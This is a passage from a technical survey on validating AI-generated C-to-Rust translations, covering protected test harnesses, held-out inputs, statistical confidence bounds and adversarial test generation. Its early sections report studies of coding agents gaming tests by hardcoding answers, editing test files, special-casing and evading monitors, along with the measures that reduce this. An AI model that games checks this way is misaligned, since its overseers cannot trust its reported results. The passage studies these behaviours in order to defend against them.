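In ACToR, Li and colleagues divide these permissions between two agents. The translator may change only the Rust source. The discriminator, which looks for differences in the programs' behavior, may change only the test cases. Neither may change the C code, its documentation or the build scripts. ACToR enforces these limits by restoring every file outside an agent's permitted set after each iteration. An agent can therefore alter a protected file until the iteration ends, so a system that copies this design should restore the files before it runs the final tests.

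Separate programs, called validators, check each agent's work. The translator's validator checks that the Rust compiles, contains no `unsafe` code and passes every test. If any check fails, the translator has to try again, up to a limit. The discriminator's validator checks that there are exactly as many new tests as requested, that the C runs successfully and consistently on each of them, and that the new tests reveal a mismatch with the current Rust.

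This last requirement gives the discriminator a reason to keep its comparisons strict. If one of its rules for ignoring trivial differences hid every difference, the discriminator's own tests would fail validation. A rule could still be broad enough to hide other errors later, so the rules need review even with separate permissions.

Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original, valid tasks. Making the tests read-only restored most of the performance on valid tasks and stopped agents from passing by editing the tests, but it did not stop special-casing or false equality. A translation loop can combine both restrictions by giving the translator read-only access to one set of tests and hiding another.

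The final verdict should come from a grader outside the translator's workspace, with its own copy of the tests. In the FrogNano study, none of the confirmed attempts to cheat succeeded, in part because the system overwrote any grading tests that the agent had edited. Dhuri likewise judged agents by hidden tests and by logs that the agents couldn't change, and treated the agents' own reports only as claims. The clean machine that detects calls to the original C can also run this grader.

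The comparison should also run in a separate process from the translated code. If a harness loads the translation as a library, a call to `std::process::exit(0)` in the Rust code ends the harness too, with a success code. A translator could include this call without intending to cheat the test, because many C programs call `exit` when they finish. A grader in its own process can require a complete list of results before it records a pass.

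Changes to the comparison rules need their own review. A reviewer can rerun all the stored tests under the old and new rules and list every result that changes from fail to pass. A rule that replaces the program's path in error messages should affect only those messages. If it also clears a failure in a calculation, it is too broad. The reviewer can be a person or another model, but should not be the translator. Planting bugs, which a later section covers, can show whether the whole harness still catches errors after the change.

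Model developers can also discourage tampering during training. The Qwen Team penalized runs in which a monitor detected suspicious behavior, mainly looking up existing fixes. On three benchmarks, the average share of tasks the agent solved with a detected shortcut fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, while the share solved without one rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. But the penalty and the measurement relied on the same kind of monitor, so the agent may also have learned shortcuts that the monitor misses.

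### Letting the translator report a bad test

Even a protected harness can include a test that no faithful translation can pass. If the only outcomes are pass and fail, the translator can either keep failing or find a way around the test. Gomez tested whether it would help to add a third option, reporting the faulty test to an independent authority. Agents had a tool for reporting, a written policy that prohibited hardcoded answers and changes to test files, both, or neither. Each of these four conditions had 360 runs, spread evenly over the eight models and nine faulty problems.

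| Condition | Hardcoded answers | Changed test files | Share of runs with hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 35 | 23.6% |
| Reporting tool | 32 | 22 | 15.0% |
| Policy | 12 | 23 | 9.7% |
| Both | 4 | 15 | 5.3% |

A short prohibition in the prompt reduced the rate to 16.9%, a smaller drop than the policy document produced. With both the tool and the policy, six of the eight models stopped hacking, and all the remaining cases came from two Gemini models. Test-file changes fell much less than hardcoding, so a reporting tool does not replace restrictions on write access.

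The agents solved 52.5% of the problems with both measures and 50.6% with neither, a difference well within chance, so they did not simply give up. In 153 of their 154 reports, they correctly identified the fault in the test. A maintainer could use such reports to repair the tests.

The effect may not be the same size in translation. All nine problems came from programming contests. Gomez also excluded six models that hacked in fewer than 8% of baseline runs, so the 23.6% baseline rate is higher than a typical set of models would show. The prompt also told agents that reporting was always better than gaming the tests, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of this advice.

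Zhong and colleagues found a similar effect when they let agents stop and ask for human help. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, the cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for OpenAI's o3. The option reduced Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less.

A translation loop can check many of these reports automatically because it has the original program. If the translator reports that a test expects the wrong value, the loop can run the C program on that input with sanitizers. If the result is well-defined but differs from the expected value, the loop can correct the test. If the sanitizers detect undefined behavior, it can remove the test. Otherwise, the loop should keep the test and mark the case as unresolved until someone reviews it, because counting it as a pass would let the translator skip tests by reporting them.

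## Choosing held-out inputs and keeping them unseen

A translation can still overfit the visible tests after any bad ones have been corrected. Held-out inputs show whether it also matches the C code on inputs outside those tests. They are useful only if they differ from the visible tests in ways that matter and the translator has had no information about them.

Some of the files that Hassnain re-tested record which inputs a check ran. In those files, 105 of the 109 defects in accepted translations appeared only on inputs the check had never tried, so a stricter comparison of the outputs would not have caught those defects.

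### Where the inputs come from

The simplest source of held-out inputs is the existing test suite. A team sets some tests aside at random before translation starts and shows the translator the rest. This exposes special-casing, but as in EvilGenie, both parts of the suite have the same gaps. If nobody who wrote tests for `clamp_digit` thought of leading spaces, neither part will test them.

A generator that produces a different kind of input can fill such gaps. The parser version of `clamp_digit` returns the same result as the C on every ordinary whole number written in decimal, so a generator that picks integers and converts them to text could run a million cases without exposing the mistake. A generator that picks five printable characters at random would expose it within thirty strings about 95% of the time. About one such string in ten starts with a digit from 1 to 9, and unless the other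 four characters are digits too, the C reads the number at the front and the Rust returns 0.

Random strings have their own weakness, since few of them contain a negative number or one above 9. Each source finds some errors and tends to miss others:

| Source | Good at finding | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random split of the visible tests | Special-casing | Whatever the whole suite overlooks |
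| A different generator | Errors on kinds of input that the visible tests lack | Inputs outside its own range |
| Combinations of features | Features that work only separately | Errors within one rarely used feature |
| Boundary and malformed inputs | Crashes, size limits, wrong error handling | Errors on ordinary inputs |
| Hidden benchmark tests | Differences between translators | Behavior that the benchmark doesn't test |
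| Real traffic | Quirks that users rely on | Rare and hostile inputs |

### Edge cases and combinations

Syzygy's million random inputs did not include the empty input. One handwritten test of that input would have exposed an error, which occurs because the body of the C loop always runs at least once.

Random inputs are also likely to miss the crash in the AdaTrans translation that fails when n is 1. If a generator picks n evenly from 1 to 1,000, a hundred cases will include the value 1 less than 10% of the time. Random generation is poor at reaching a few special values, so a held-out set should also include a short list of deliberately chosen cases, such as empty input, a single item and the largest permitted size.

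Testers can also find inputs by reading the C source. Schesch and Ernst traced several of ACTOR's failures to limits in how the C code reads text. In three cases, the C code stopped at the first zero byte while the Rust code kept reading. In two, the C code split an overlong line and misread the second part as a new command, and in two more it silently truncated long input. If a C program reads lines into a buffer that holds 99 characters, a tester can try lines of 98, 99, 100 and 101 characters. The harness still has to screen these inputs for undefined behavior, which is common near the limits of a buffer.

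A test suite can also omit a whole category of input. Claude's C Compiler, which a team of Claude agents wrote in Rust, passes nearly all of GCC's torture tests, a collection of mostly valid programs that tend to break compilers. More tests of that kind would not have revealed the compiler's main fault on SpecBench, which was accepting invalid programs. If a C program validates its input, the held-out set for its translation needs inputs that the original rejects, and the harness should check that the Rust version rejects them too.

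Visible tests often cover one feature at a time, as in SpecBench, so combinations are another likely place for errors. Most programs have too many combinations to test them all. Twenty on-off options have 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and over a million combinations in total. Hassnain stopped at pairs, with up to 3,000 cases for each command-line program. Testing pairs misses errors that need three particular options at once, but it finds any feature that one other option breaks, provided that the input file exercises it.

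Some programs have so few possible inputs that sampling is unnecessary. One of Liu and colleagues' generators for AdaTrans picks two squares of a chessboard at random. There are only 4,096 such pairs, so a harness could run them all.

### ACTOR on tests it never saw

Schesch and Ernst gave ACTOR's agent a folder with the C source and build files but none of the benchmark's tests or expected outputs. The agent translated the program and then, in a validation step, wrote its own tests, ran them on both versions and repaired the Rust. The researchers evaluated the result with the benchmark's hidden tests.

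On the 338 cases of a benchmark from DARPA's TRACTOR program, ACTOR passed 325 with the validation step and 230 without it, so repair improved the results on hidden tests. This is close to the controlled comparison that Hassnain's re-test could not provide, because the same agent translated the same programs with and without a repair loop, and both sets of translations were scored on tests outside the loop.

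However, 92 of the 95 additional passes came from one program, SPHINCS+, which computes digital signatures. Its C code builds in 128 configurations, and the benchmark counts each as a case. With validation, all 128 passed, up from 36. On the other 210 cases, passes rose only from 194 to 197, which could be chance, since results vary between runs. The 128 configurations share most of their code, so one mistake can make dozens of them fail. When Schesch and Ernst ran ACTOR with Codex and GPT-5.4, 84 configurations failed because the translation got only one of the hash functions right.

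SPHINCS+ also suits a repair loop unusually well. A hash function turns any input into a seemingly random string of bits, and almost any error changes the result. Schesch and Ernst point out that even simple tests fail unless the Rust uses the same algorithm as the C. The agent's tests would catch far fewer errors in a program that ignores most of its input.

The agent never saw the hidden tests, but its developers tuned the prompts on the programs in the benchmark. In an early attempt on SPHINCS+, the agent hard-coded one hash function and broke the other 127 configurations, so the developers added instructions for programs with several configurations. When they removed those instructions from the version that runs on Claude Code, its score fell from 319 to 204. The instructions are sensible for any such program, but the 325 passes partly measure how well the prompts fit this benchmark.

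In an independent trial, DARPA's team chose libgit2 as a new test program and ran six translators on it. According to Schesch and Ernst, the team found that only ACTOR's output was close to correct. Testing on a program the developers didn't choose can reveal tuning that new inputs for familiar programs would miss. The result is somewhat reassuring, though one program is a small sample.

Hidden tests can also be wrong. On 87 CRUST-Bench projects, ACTOR passed 56 without seeing the tests and 82 when it could read them. Only five of the 26 extra passes came from repairing translation errors; in the other 21, the tests contradicted the C code. The gap therefore overstates how much ACTOR's own tests need to improve, which Schesch and Ernst use it to measure. Expected outputs for held-out inputs should come from running the C code, even when a benchmark supplies its own. Passing correct hidden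 tests does not rule out errors either, as the 26 false passes among ACTOR's translations showed.

### Reboot, AdaTrans and ORBIT

*Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* has the most detailed held-out results for larger programs. Its system, Reboot, removes features from a C interpreter until only a minimal program remains. It translates that program, then restores the features in stages and tests each stage. The researchers used it to translate six interpreters, and every translation passed all the tests the system had used.

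They also spent 10 to 20 hours per program writing separate validation tests. For each interpreter, they wrote about ten short programs for it to run, expanded the set with a coding agent, and ran the tests on the original C to confirm the expected outputs. They ran these tests on the Rust only after the whole translation was complete.

| Interpreter | Lines of C | Tests used in translation | Validation tests passed |
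|---|---|---|---|
| wren | 8,325 | 851 | 91.8% |
| awk | 6,332 | 279 | 78.8% |
| gnu-bc | 7,525 | 134 | 78.6% |
| mujs | 17,090 | 187 | 74.8% |
| picoc | 8,486 | 154 | 69.5% |
| pocketpy | 23,271 | 83 | 61.6% |

The generalization gap ranges from 8 to 38 points. Special-casing probably doesn't explain most of it, because a separate agent checked each stage for skipped tests and hardcoded answers. The program with the most visible tests did best, and the largest program, which had the fewest, did worst. Six programs are too few to separate the effects of size and testing, and the counts are of test files, each of which may contain many tests.

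The visible tests for pocketpy ran 81% of the lines in its C code, yet its translation failed more than a third of the validation tests. Running a line once shows only that it works for one set of values.

The mujs translation scored 74.8% on these validation tests but 83.9% on the public conformance suite. Each score depends on what its suite tests, so neither is the true pass rate. The scores are more useful for comparing methods on the same suite. For example, translating in stages raised validation pass rates by 6–20% compared with the same agents working without stages. Reboot translated each program once, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models may do better.

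AdaTrans has smaller programs but more of them. In the run described earlier, nine of the 97 translations that passed the example tests failed the larger held-out set. That run was the best of three, solving 85% of the problems while the others solved 80% and 79%, so its number of overfit translations may not be typical.

One passage in their paper describes the loop as running a suite of generated tests, which would mean that the larger set was not held out. According to the evaluation, however, the loop used only the examples. The results support this, because the nine translations that passed the loop would not have failed tests in the larger set afterwards if the loop had already run them.

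AdaTrans also provides evidence that repair does more than select lucky attempts. Liu and colleagues had the same model translate each problem from scratch and estimated that at least one of 20 independent attempts would pass the held-out tests 61% of the time, compared with an average of 81% for AdaTrans with up to 20 rounds of repair. The comparison favors independent attempts, because it counts a problem as solved if any of the 20 passes the held-out tests, whereas AdaTrans has to choose its answer without them. AdaTrans's higher rate may come partly from the repair instructions and Rust documentation it adds to the prompts.

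Liu and colleagues also accounted for the model's training data, which ended in October 2023, by using contest problems published after September 2024. A model's training data may include well-known C programs and public test suites, even tests that the repair loop never used. Generating new inputs and running the C program on them avoids this problem for the tests, but the model may still have memorized the program.

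Hassnain's survey credits three systems with held-out results: ORBIT (an agentic translator that Farrukh and colleagues introduced in 2026), ACToR, and a system that rewrites raw pointers.

### Checking against a live system

Users often depend on behavior that nobody thought to test. *How Anthropic runs large-scale code migrations with Claude Code* describes how a developer used Claude to move Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust. The port produced a million lines of code in less than two weeks and passed all of Bun's existing tests, but Anthropic reports that nineteen regressions surfaced after the new code replaced the old. The developers have since fixed them all.

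Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes the same problem in a live service. Customers' programs reach Claude through this API, and Anthropic wanted to replace its Python code with Rust to use less computing power per request. Claude wrote a first version of the core code in about a week. Verifying it was harder, because users of a live system rely on quirks its test suite doesn't cover and nobody could fully define correct behavior. The engineers therefore checked the new API against the existing one, and teams of Claude agents tracked down and fixed the differences. The method works for C as well as Python.

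A common way to check a replacement service is shadowing. The old program answers each request as usual, while the new one receives a copy and the harness compares the two answers. Users see only the old program's answer, so the translation's wrong answers don't reach them. If requests change something, such as by charging a customer or deleting a file, running both versions on the same data does damage, so the new version needs its own copy. If the program reads private files, someone must also decide who may see the inputs that expose a difference.

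Real traffic has the right mix of inputs for estimating how often users would encounter an error, as long as they keep using the program in the same way. It is much less useful for finding rare failures. An error that affects one request in a million has only about a 10% chance of appearing among 100,000 copied requests, yet it would occur about 100 times a day in a service that handles 100 million daily requests. Attackers also choose inputs that ordinary users never send. In Google's port of giflib, the team compared the two versions on more than 30 million real GIF files, but fuzzing exposed the two faults in the C code.

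### What a clean result proves

Suppose that a tester draws `n` inputs at random from some distribution, such as the output of a generator or a day's traffic, and finds no differences. If the translation's failure rate on that distribution is `p`, the chance of seeing no failures is `(1 − p)^n`, as before, which is at most `e^(−pn)`. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on `p` with 95% confidence:

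```
e^(−pn) = 0.05
p = ln(1/0.05) / n ≈ 3/n
```

With 300 inputs and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%. A translation with a higher failure rate would pass all 300 tests less than 5% of the time.

This calculation assumes that the tester judges one translation. If a repair loop tries up to `k` candidates on the same 300 inputs and stops at the first pass, the chance that any candidate with failure rate `p` or higher gets through is at most `k` times as large. The bound becomes:

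```
k · e^(−pn) = 0.05
p = ln(k/0.05) / n
```

For 20 candidates and 300 inputs, this is 2%. Because of the logarithm, more candidates raise the bound slowly, while more inputs lower it in direct proportion:

| Candidates tried | 300 inputs | 3,000 inputs | 30,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.10% | 0.010% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 0.20% | 0.020% |
| 1,000 | 3.3% | 0.33% | 0.033% |

`k` must include every candidate tested on the held-out set. If a team tries five models with 20 attempts each, `k` is 100. Attempts made before someone rewrote the prompt also count.

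The formula holds only if the loop's only feedback is whether the whole suite passed. The translator's second candidate is then whatever it writes after one failure, its third is whatever it writes after two, and so on. The held-out inputs determine when this sequence stops but can't influence what is in it, so the calculation can treat the `k` candidates as if the translator had written them all before the tester drew the inputs.

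The 95% means that if many teams followed the whole procedure, at most one in 20 would accept a translation with a failure rate above the bound. Among accepted translations, the share above the bound can be higher than one in 20. When a translator almost never gets a program right, most of the few translations that pass could still have failure rates above the bound.

The inputs also need to be independent draws. A thousand near copies of one file provide little more evidence than the file itself, and the 128 configurations of SPHINCS+ amount to far fewer than 128 separate trials. Handwritten edge cases can find errors that random inputs miss, but they don't count toward `n` because they aren't a random sample.

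### The bound covers only the sampled inputs

By the formula, Syzygy's million passing inputs would put the failure rate below about three in a million. That bound applies only to the kind of inputs the generator produces, so the translation could still fail every time it receives empty input.

The generator may also produce some kinds of input too rarely. Suppose 5% of a program's users put spaces before numbers, but the generator does so once in 10,000 inputs. With 3,000 clean inputs, the bound is 0.1%, but the tester has probably not tried any leading spaces, so all of those users could still get wrong answers.

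A tester can reduce this risk by dividing the inputs into groups and drawing a separate sample from each. For `clamp_digit`, the groups might be plain numbers, numbers with leading spaces, numbers followed by text, and strings without digits. To make one 95% statement that covers all `g` groups, the tester replaces `k` with `g · k`. With ten groups, 20 candidates and 300 inputs per group, the failure rate is below 2.8% in every group. This bound is weaker than the 0.2% that a single sample of 3,000 inputs would give, but it applies to each group the tester thought to define, however often users send that kind of input.

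### Returning a failing input

Once the loop returns a failing input to the translator, the bound no longer holds for the set it came from. In the extreme case, the translator adds each returned input and its expected output to a lookup table. After at most 300 rounds, the table passes all 300 tests, although it may be wrong on every other input.

An honest translator can have the same problem to a lesser degree. Each returned input leads it to write code it would not otherwise have written, so the next candidate depends on the inputs that will be used to test it. The candidates are then no longer the fixed list that the calculation requires.

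Returning only a score is safer but still reveals a lot. With 300 tests, a failed attempt can have any of 300 scores, and the translator could respond differently to each one. Over 20 rounds, the number of candidates it might write is about 300 to the 19th power. Replacing `k` with that number raises the bound from 2% to 37%, and a tester would need about 8,800 inputs to bring it back to 2%. This is a worst case, since a real translator wouldn't use the scores so efficiently. But scores can cause overfitting in practice, as they did for the students in Smith and colleagues' experiment. Pass-or-fail feedback avoids this leak but doesn't prevent selection, so `k` remains in the formula.

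The simplest remedy is to replace any held-out input once information about it reaches the translator. The old input moves to the visible tests, where it helps prevent the same error from returning. This also applies when a developer reads a failing case and changes the prompt, because the new prompt carries information about the case.

Replacing only the returned inputs is not quite enough, because the inputs that passed also influenced which candidates survived, and the loop implicitly revealed to the translator that they passed. A cleaner method is to draw a completely new sample for each candidate. The translator may then see every earlier failure, because it finishes each candidate before anyone draws the inputs used to test it. The bound is again `ln(k/0.05)/n`, where `n` is now the number of inputs in each sample.

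Adding test inputs is easier in translation than in most software testing, where someone has to determine the right answer for every new input. The C program's output serves as the answer, so the harness only has to run the two programs and screen for undefined behavior. A generator with a secret random seed can produce as many samples as the loop needs. The harness should store the seed or the inputs so that others can repeat the test.

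Handwritten tests and customers' files are harder to replace. A team can make a limited set last longer by putting it in random order and stopping at the first failure. Each candidate starts where the last one stopped, so it runs only on inputs that no earlier candidate has used. A candidate that fails on 10% of inputs uses about ten on average. The loop accepts a candidate only after, say, 300 passes in a row, and the bound for `k` candidates is the same as before. The team can show the translator each failing input without affecting the inputs that remain.

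### The reusable holdout

Statisticians have studied a more general version of this problem, in which an analyst chooses each new question after seeing the answers to earlier ones. *The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposed a way to reuse held-out data in this setting. The analyst works with training data and uses an algorithm called Thresholdout to check each result against the held-out data. If the training and held-out answers differ by less than a threshold, the algorithm returns the training answer, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out data. Otherwise, it returns the held-out answer with random noise added. The threshold is noisy too, so the analyst can't work out exactly how close the two answers were.

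Each time the answers differ, the algorithm uses up part of a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the analyst needs new held-out data. An analyst who rarely overfits can therefore ask a very large number of questions before needing new data, many more than one who overfits often.

Dwork and colleagues demonstrated Thresholdout on artificial data with random labels, which no rule could predict better than chance. When they repeatedly used an ordinary held-out set to choose which variables to include, the resulting rule appeared to do clearly better than chance on that set. When they used Thresholdout instead, the estimated accuracy was correctly no better than chance.

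A translation loop could measure pass rates on visible and held-out tests, and report the visible rate when the two are close. This could help a developer compare dozens of prompts or models without overfitting the held-out tests, if there are enough tests to keep the noise small.

The method is less suitable for accepting an individual translation. Equivalence requires agreement on every input, and noise of one or two percentage points would hide a failure rate of 1%. The method also doesn't return failing inputs, which the translator needs to make a repair. When the C program can be run on new inputs to get the expected outputs, drawing a fresh sample is simpler and gives a tighter bound.

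### Estimating what a fuzzer has not found

The bound assumes that every input comes from the same distribution. Many fuzzers violate this assumption by design. They save inputs that reach new code and create later inputs by altering the saved ones, so the distribution shifts during a run, and late inputs may be very different from early ones.

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, compared fuzzing to an ecologist's survey of species. Each input is like an animal caught in a trap, and the parts of the program it runs are like its species. A survey that keeps catching species it has seen only once has probably missed many others. The Good–Turing estimate makes this precise. If `f1` is the number of species that have appeared exactly once in `n` observations, then the chance that the next observation is a new species is roughly:

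```
f1 / n
```

Suppose a fuzzer has run a million inputs and 40 branches of the program have each run on exactly one of them. The chance that the next input reaches a new branch is about 40 in a million, or one in 25,000. A high chance suggests that the run should continue, since the fuzzer is still finding untested parts of the program.

In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) applied this idea to fuzzers that steer towards new code. Residual risk is the chance that the next input would expose an error when none has appeared so far. They argue that the chance of reaching new code is a good upper bound on this risk. But they also found that the usual estimates, which assume a fixed distribution, are far too low for these fuzzers, because a fuzzer becomes more likely to reach a particular error as it saves more useful inputs. An engineer who stops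 when the usual estimate looks small enough might need to run the fuzzer many times longer to reach that level of risk. They proposed new estimators that correct for this.

A translation team can avoid the difficulty by using a steering fuzzer during repair and a fixed generator for the final judgment. The generator can still use the fuzzer's saved inputs and its rules for altering them. If the team freezes both and generates each new input from them independently of the others, the distribution stays the same throughout the final run. The `ln(k/0.05)/n` bound then applies to that distribution if the team tests each candidate on a fresh sample.

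Coverage-based estimates need more caution in translation than in a search for crashes, because the Rust translation can give a wrong answer without running any new code. In VERT's hexagonal-number function, the inputs 0 and 1 together run every line. A fuzzer that had tried only those two values many times would have no new code left to find but would have missed the error.

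## Searching for inputs on which the C and the Rust disagree

A search can look directly for inputs on which the two programs disagree, rather than for inputs that reach new code. A second language model can compare the C and the Rust and propose inputs on which they might differ, and a fuzzer can try thousands of variations on each. A solver can treat the input as an unknown and check whether any value makes the outputs differ. Where the C's behaviour is well-defined, each disagreement is a translation error to repair. Finding none is some evidence that the programs are equivalent, but proves it only if the method covers every input.

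### ACToR's loop

In ACToR, the translator writes the Rust and a second agent, the discriminator, looks for its mistakes. Li and colleagues took the idea from generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces fake data while another learns to recognize it. ACToR doesn't train either of its models. From round to round, only the Rust program and the list of tests change. Slightly simplified, the algorithm is:

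```
rs = the translator's first version that passes the seed tests T0
T  = T0
repeat MaxIter times:
    repeat:
        batch = discriminator(c, rs)
    until batch is valid and exposes a mismatch, or retries run out
    T = T + batch
    while rs fails a test in T and retries remain:
        rs = translator(c, rs, T)
return rs, T
```

In the main experiments, `T0` held 15 handwritten tests for each program, and the loop ran for ten rounds with three new tests in each. The discriminator is prompted to write three tests that the current Rust fails, although the pseudocode accepts a batch with only one such test. If the retries run out, the pseudocode adds the last batch even if it is invalid, so a team copying the design should discard invalid tests before adding the batch.

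Tests never leave `T`, so each repair also has to pass every earlier test. Suppose that ACToR starts with the parser version of `clamp_digit`, which passes `"3"`, `"12"` and `"-1"`. The discriminator sees `str::parse` in the Rust and `atoi` in the C, and it submits `" 7"`, `"7 apples"` and `"12abc"`. The translator might respond by skipping leading spaces and collecting digits and signs:

```rust
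fn clamp_digit(s: &str) -> i32 {
    let number: String = s
        .trim_start()
        .chars()
        .take_while(|c| c.is_ascii_digit() || "+-".contains(*c))
        .collect();
    number.parse::<i32>().unwrap_or(0).clamp(0, 9)
}
```

This version passes all six tests. In the next round, the discriminator can read the new code and try `"5-3"`. The C stops at the minus sign and returns 5, while the Rust collects the whole string, fails to parse it and returns 0. A fixed test suite is unlikely to contain `"5-3"`, because the input matters only for this particular mistake.

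ACToR stops after a fixed number of rounds, whether or not the discriminator is still finding mismatches. The last step is a repair, so the discriminator never examines the version that ACToR returns. Weiss and colleagues' loop, by contrast, accepts a translation only after a fuzzer has tested it and found no mismatches.

The discriminator must also produce mismatches when few real ones are left, which may push it towards false ones. ACToR filters tests by comparing two differently compiled copies of the C, but this can miss undefined behavior, such as that caused by the oversized number `"4294967295"` in `clamp_digit`. Both copies would normally call the same library function and agree, so the test would pass the filter and the translator would have to change correct code.

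### How the discriminator uses a fuzzer

The discriminator reads the source, tries inputs by hand, and writes its own fuzzer, which it keeps editing. For `fold`, a program that wraps long lines, it started with the previous round's fuzzer, which found nothing new. It redirected the fuzzer to other kinds of input and still found nothing, but after another change the fuzzer exposed four separate mismatches.

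Li and colleagues examined 127 such edits across ten programs. In 94 of them, the agent moved an unproductive fuzzer to a different part of the input space. In 22, it had found a mismatch and was looking for related ones. The other 11 repaired the fuzzer or did similar maintenance.

To measure how much the fuzzer helps, the researchers ran ACToR without it on six programs. They ran each version's translations on the tests generated by the other. Translations from the full system passed 73% of these tests, and those from the version without a fuzzer passed 71%, a difference that could easily be chance with about 180 tests in each set. The fuzzer reduced the cost from $240 to $211. On these small programs, most of the discriminator's success seems to come from reading the code and choosing inputs without the fuzzer.

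In the same comparison, each variant still failed more than a quarter of the other's tests after ten rounds, so each search had missed many errors that another search of nearly the same kind found. These inputs are deliberately difficult, so this does not mean that a quarter of ordinary inputs would fail.

### Results on hidden tests

The six programs are small command-line tools such as `printf` and `join`, each 303 to 528 lines of C. Each has at least 60 validation tests that neither agent sees. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, ACToR raised the average pass rate on these tests from 89.2% to 98.2%, a sixfold reduction in the failure rate. It took about two and a half hours per program and cost $201 for all six.

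Li and colleagues tried six other combinations of model and agent software, and the pass rate rose in every one. The open-weight model GLM-4.7 reached 95.3% with the ACToR loop, while Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model, reached 94.7% without it. Opus had only one translation run and ACToR had ten further rounds, so the comparison doesn't show that the loop is a better use of money than a stronger model.

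The settings made some difference:

| Change to the default settings | Hidden tests passed | Cost compared with the default |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.2% | 100% |
| One seed test instead of 15 | 94.9% | 94% |
| One new test per round instead of three | 94.7% | 86% |
| Five new tests per round | 99.6% | 129% |
| 20 rounds instead of ten | 99.6% | 210% |

The last two gains are within the normal variation between runs. Three repeats of the default run averaged 97.0%, more than a percentage point below the headline figure.

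ACToR can also repair another system's output. It raised the pass rate on held-out tests from 76.3% to 92.9% for seven programs that C2SaferRust had translated. For this experiment, the researchers allowed the translator to keep existing `unsafe` code but told it not to add any.

All these programs are single-threaded and deterministic, and take their input from the command line or files. ACToR does not handle libraries, because comparing a C library with its Rust translation requires a test driver in each language and a decision about which C and Rust values count as equal.

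### Scoring each method on the other's tests

For a larger experiment, Li and colleagues translated 57 utilities from BSDCoreUtils, including `ls`, `cp` and `xargs`. Writing good validation tests for all of them by hand was impractical, and the existing tests for the GNU versions were unsuitable because programs with the same name behave differently in the two collections.

They compared ACToR with a baseline whose second agent adds tests that run new lines of the C and never looks for mismatches. Each method produces its own tests, which its translator then learns to pass, so its score on those tests would be misleadingly high. The researchers therefore used what they call the relative pass rate:

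```
Relative pass rate of A against B
    = share of B's tests that A's final translation passes
```

A's translator never received B's tests, so they serve as held-out tests for A. They can expose a translation that has special cases for A's own tests or patches only the reported inputs. This protection is weaker if both methods generate similar tests, because A may already have repaired the errors that B's tests would reveal.

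ACToR's translations passed an average of 95.1% of the baseline's tests, while the baseline's translations passed 58.4% of ACToR's tests. ACToR scored higher on 54 of the 57 programs. Translating all 57 programs cost $1,634 with ACToR, or about six cents per line of C, and $808 with the baseline.

Since ACToR costs more per round, Li and colleagues also compared it with the baseline at about equal cost on the six smaller programs. The baseline ran for 25 rounds, which cost $220, and ACToR ran for ten, which cost $211. ACToR's translations passed 425 of the baseline's 447 tests (95.1%), while the baseline's translations passed 75 of ACToR's 177 (42.4%). Spending more on coverage tests barely helped the baseline. After ten rounds, its tests had already covered more lines of the C code than ACToR's, but its translations were still worse.

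However, the scores exaggerate ACToR's advantage because the two sets of tests are not equally hard. The baseline's agent chose inputs to run lines of code that earlier inputs had not, whether or not the Rust handled them correctly, while ACToR's discriminator chose inputs that a Rust translation had failed. Both translators used the same model, so they probably made many of the same mistakes, which ACToR's tests targeted. A baseline translation could therefore score badly on ACToR's tests even if it handled typical inputs nearly as well as ACToR's translation.

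An earlier run with Claude Sonnet 4 fits this explanation. The baseline passed 75.0% of ACToR's tests in that run, compared with 58.4% in the run with the newer Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 is unlikely to be a worse translator, so the discriminator probably wrote harder tests when it used Sonnet 4.5, although the two runs also used different versions of ACToR.

A comparison on shared tests avoids this problem. Li and colleagues used the coverage baseline's tests, which neither system had access to, to compare ACToR's translations with those Opus 4.6 wrote without the adversarial loop. ACToR did better on 32 programs, Opus did better on three, and they tied on the other 22. The loop clearly helps, but the 37-point difference in relative pass rates is a poor estimate of how much.

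### Searching for faults in the translator's advice

ACToR doesn't carry over what it learns about one program to the next. In *Translator vs. Challenger*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) use adversarial search to improve written advice that a translator can apply to many programs. Their system, TRAIL, stores this advice as "insights" with four parts: when the advice applies, what the Rust should achieve, what it must preserve and what could go wrong. An insight for `atoi`, for instance, might be to skip leading white space and then parse the rest of the string.

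An agent called the Challenger tries to find cases where the insight fails. It writes a small C program at the edge of what the insight covers, along with a Rust interface and tests containing the expected results. For example, the program might call `atoi` on `"7 apples"`. Automatic checks reject challenges that duplicate earlier ones, don't involve the insight or don't run.

The translator then has to solve the challenge while following the insight. If its Rust fails to compile or fails a test, a third agent, the Refiner, identifies which part of the insight was incomplete and proposes a change. TRAIL gives the translator the same challenge with the revised insight and keeps the revision only if the new Rust passes. The cycle repeats for a fixed number of rounds.

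The "learning" in TRAIL consists of changes to the text of the insights. The loop doesn't update any model's weights or reward the Challenger, whose task is to write programs that are likely to prove an insight wrong.

TRAIL also tests groups of insights together, since two good insights can conflict. For example, C strings end with a zero byte, and one insight may be to keep that byte while another is to build a Rust slice without it. A challenge that needs both can show that the byte belongs in the internal buffer but not in the value the function returns. TRAIL then records when each insight applies.

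Wang and colleagues tested TRAIL on the 100 projects of CRUST-Bench with three underlying models. Compared with the strongest rival system that uses a language model, it improved syntax accuracy (whether the Rust compiles) by an average of 23.1% and semantic accuracy (whether it behaves correctly on the tests) by 15.9%. Both gains are relative, so if a rival got half the tests right, a 15.9% gain would bring that to about 58%. Schesch and Ernst found that some of CRUST-Bench's tests contradict the C code. The refined insights also remained useful on 20 projects from another benchmark, which suggests that they apply beyond the programs they came from.

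The insights can also overfit, because TRAIL accepts a revision if it works on the challenge that prompted it, much as a repair loop accepts a patch for a reported input. Later rounds bring new challenges, but TRAIL reruns only the current one before accepting a revision, so the revision could undo an earlier improvement. ACToR's growing list of tests guards against this.

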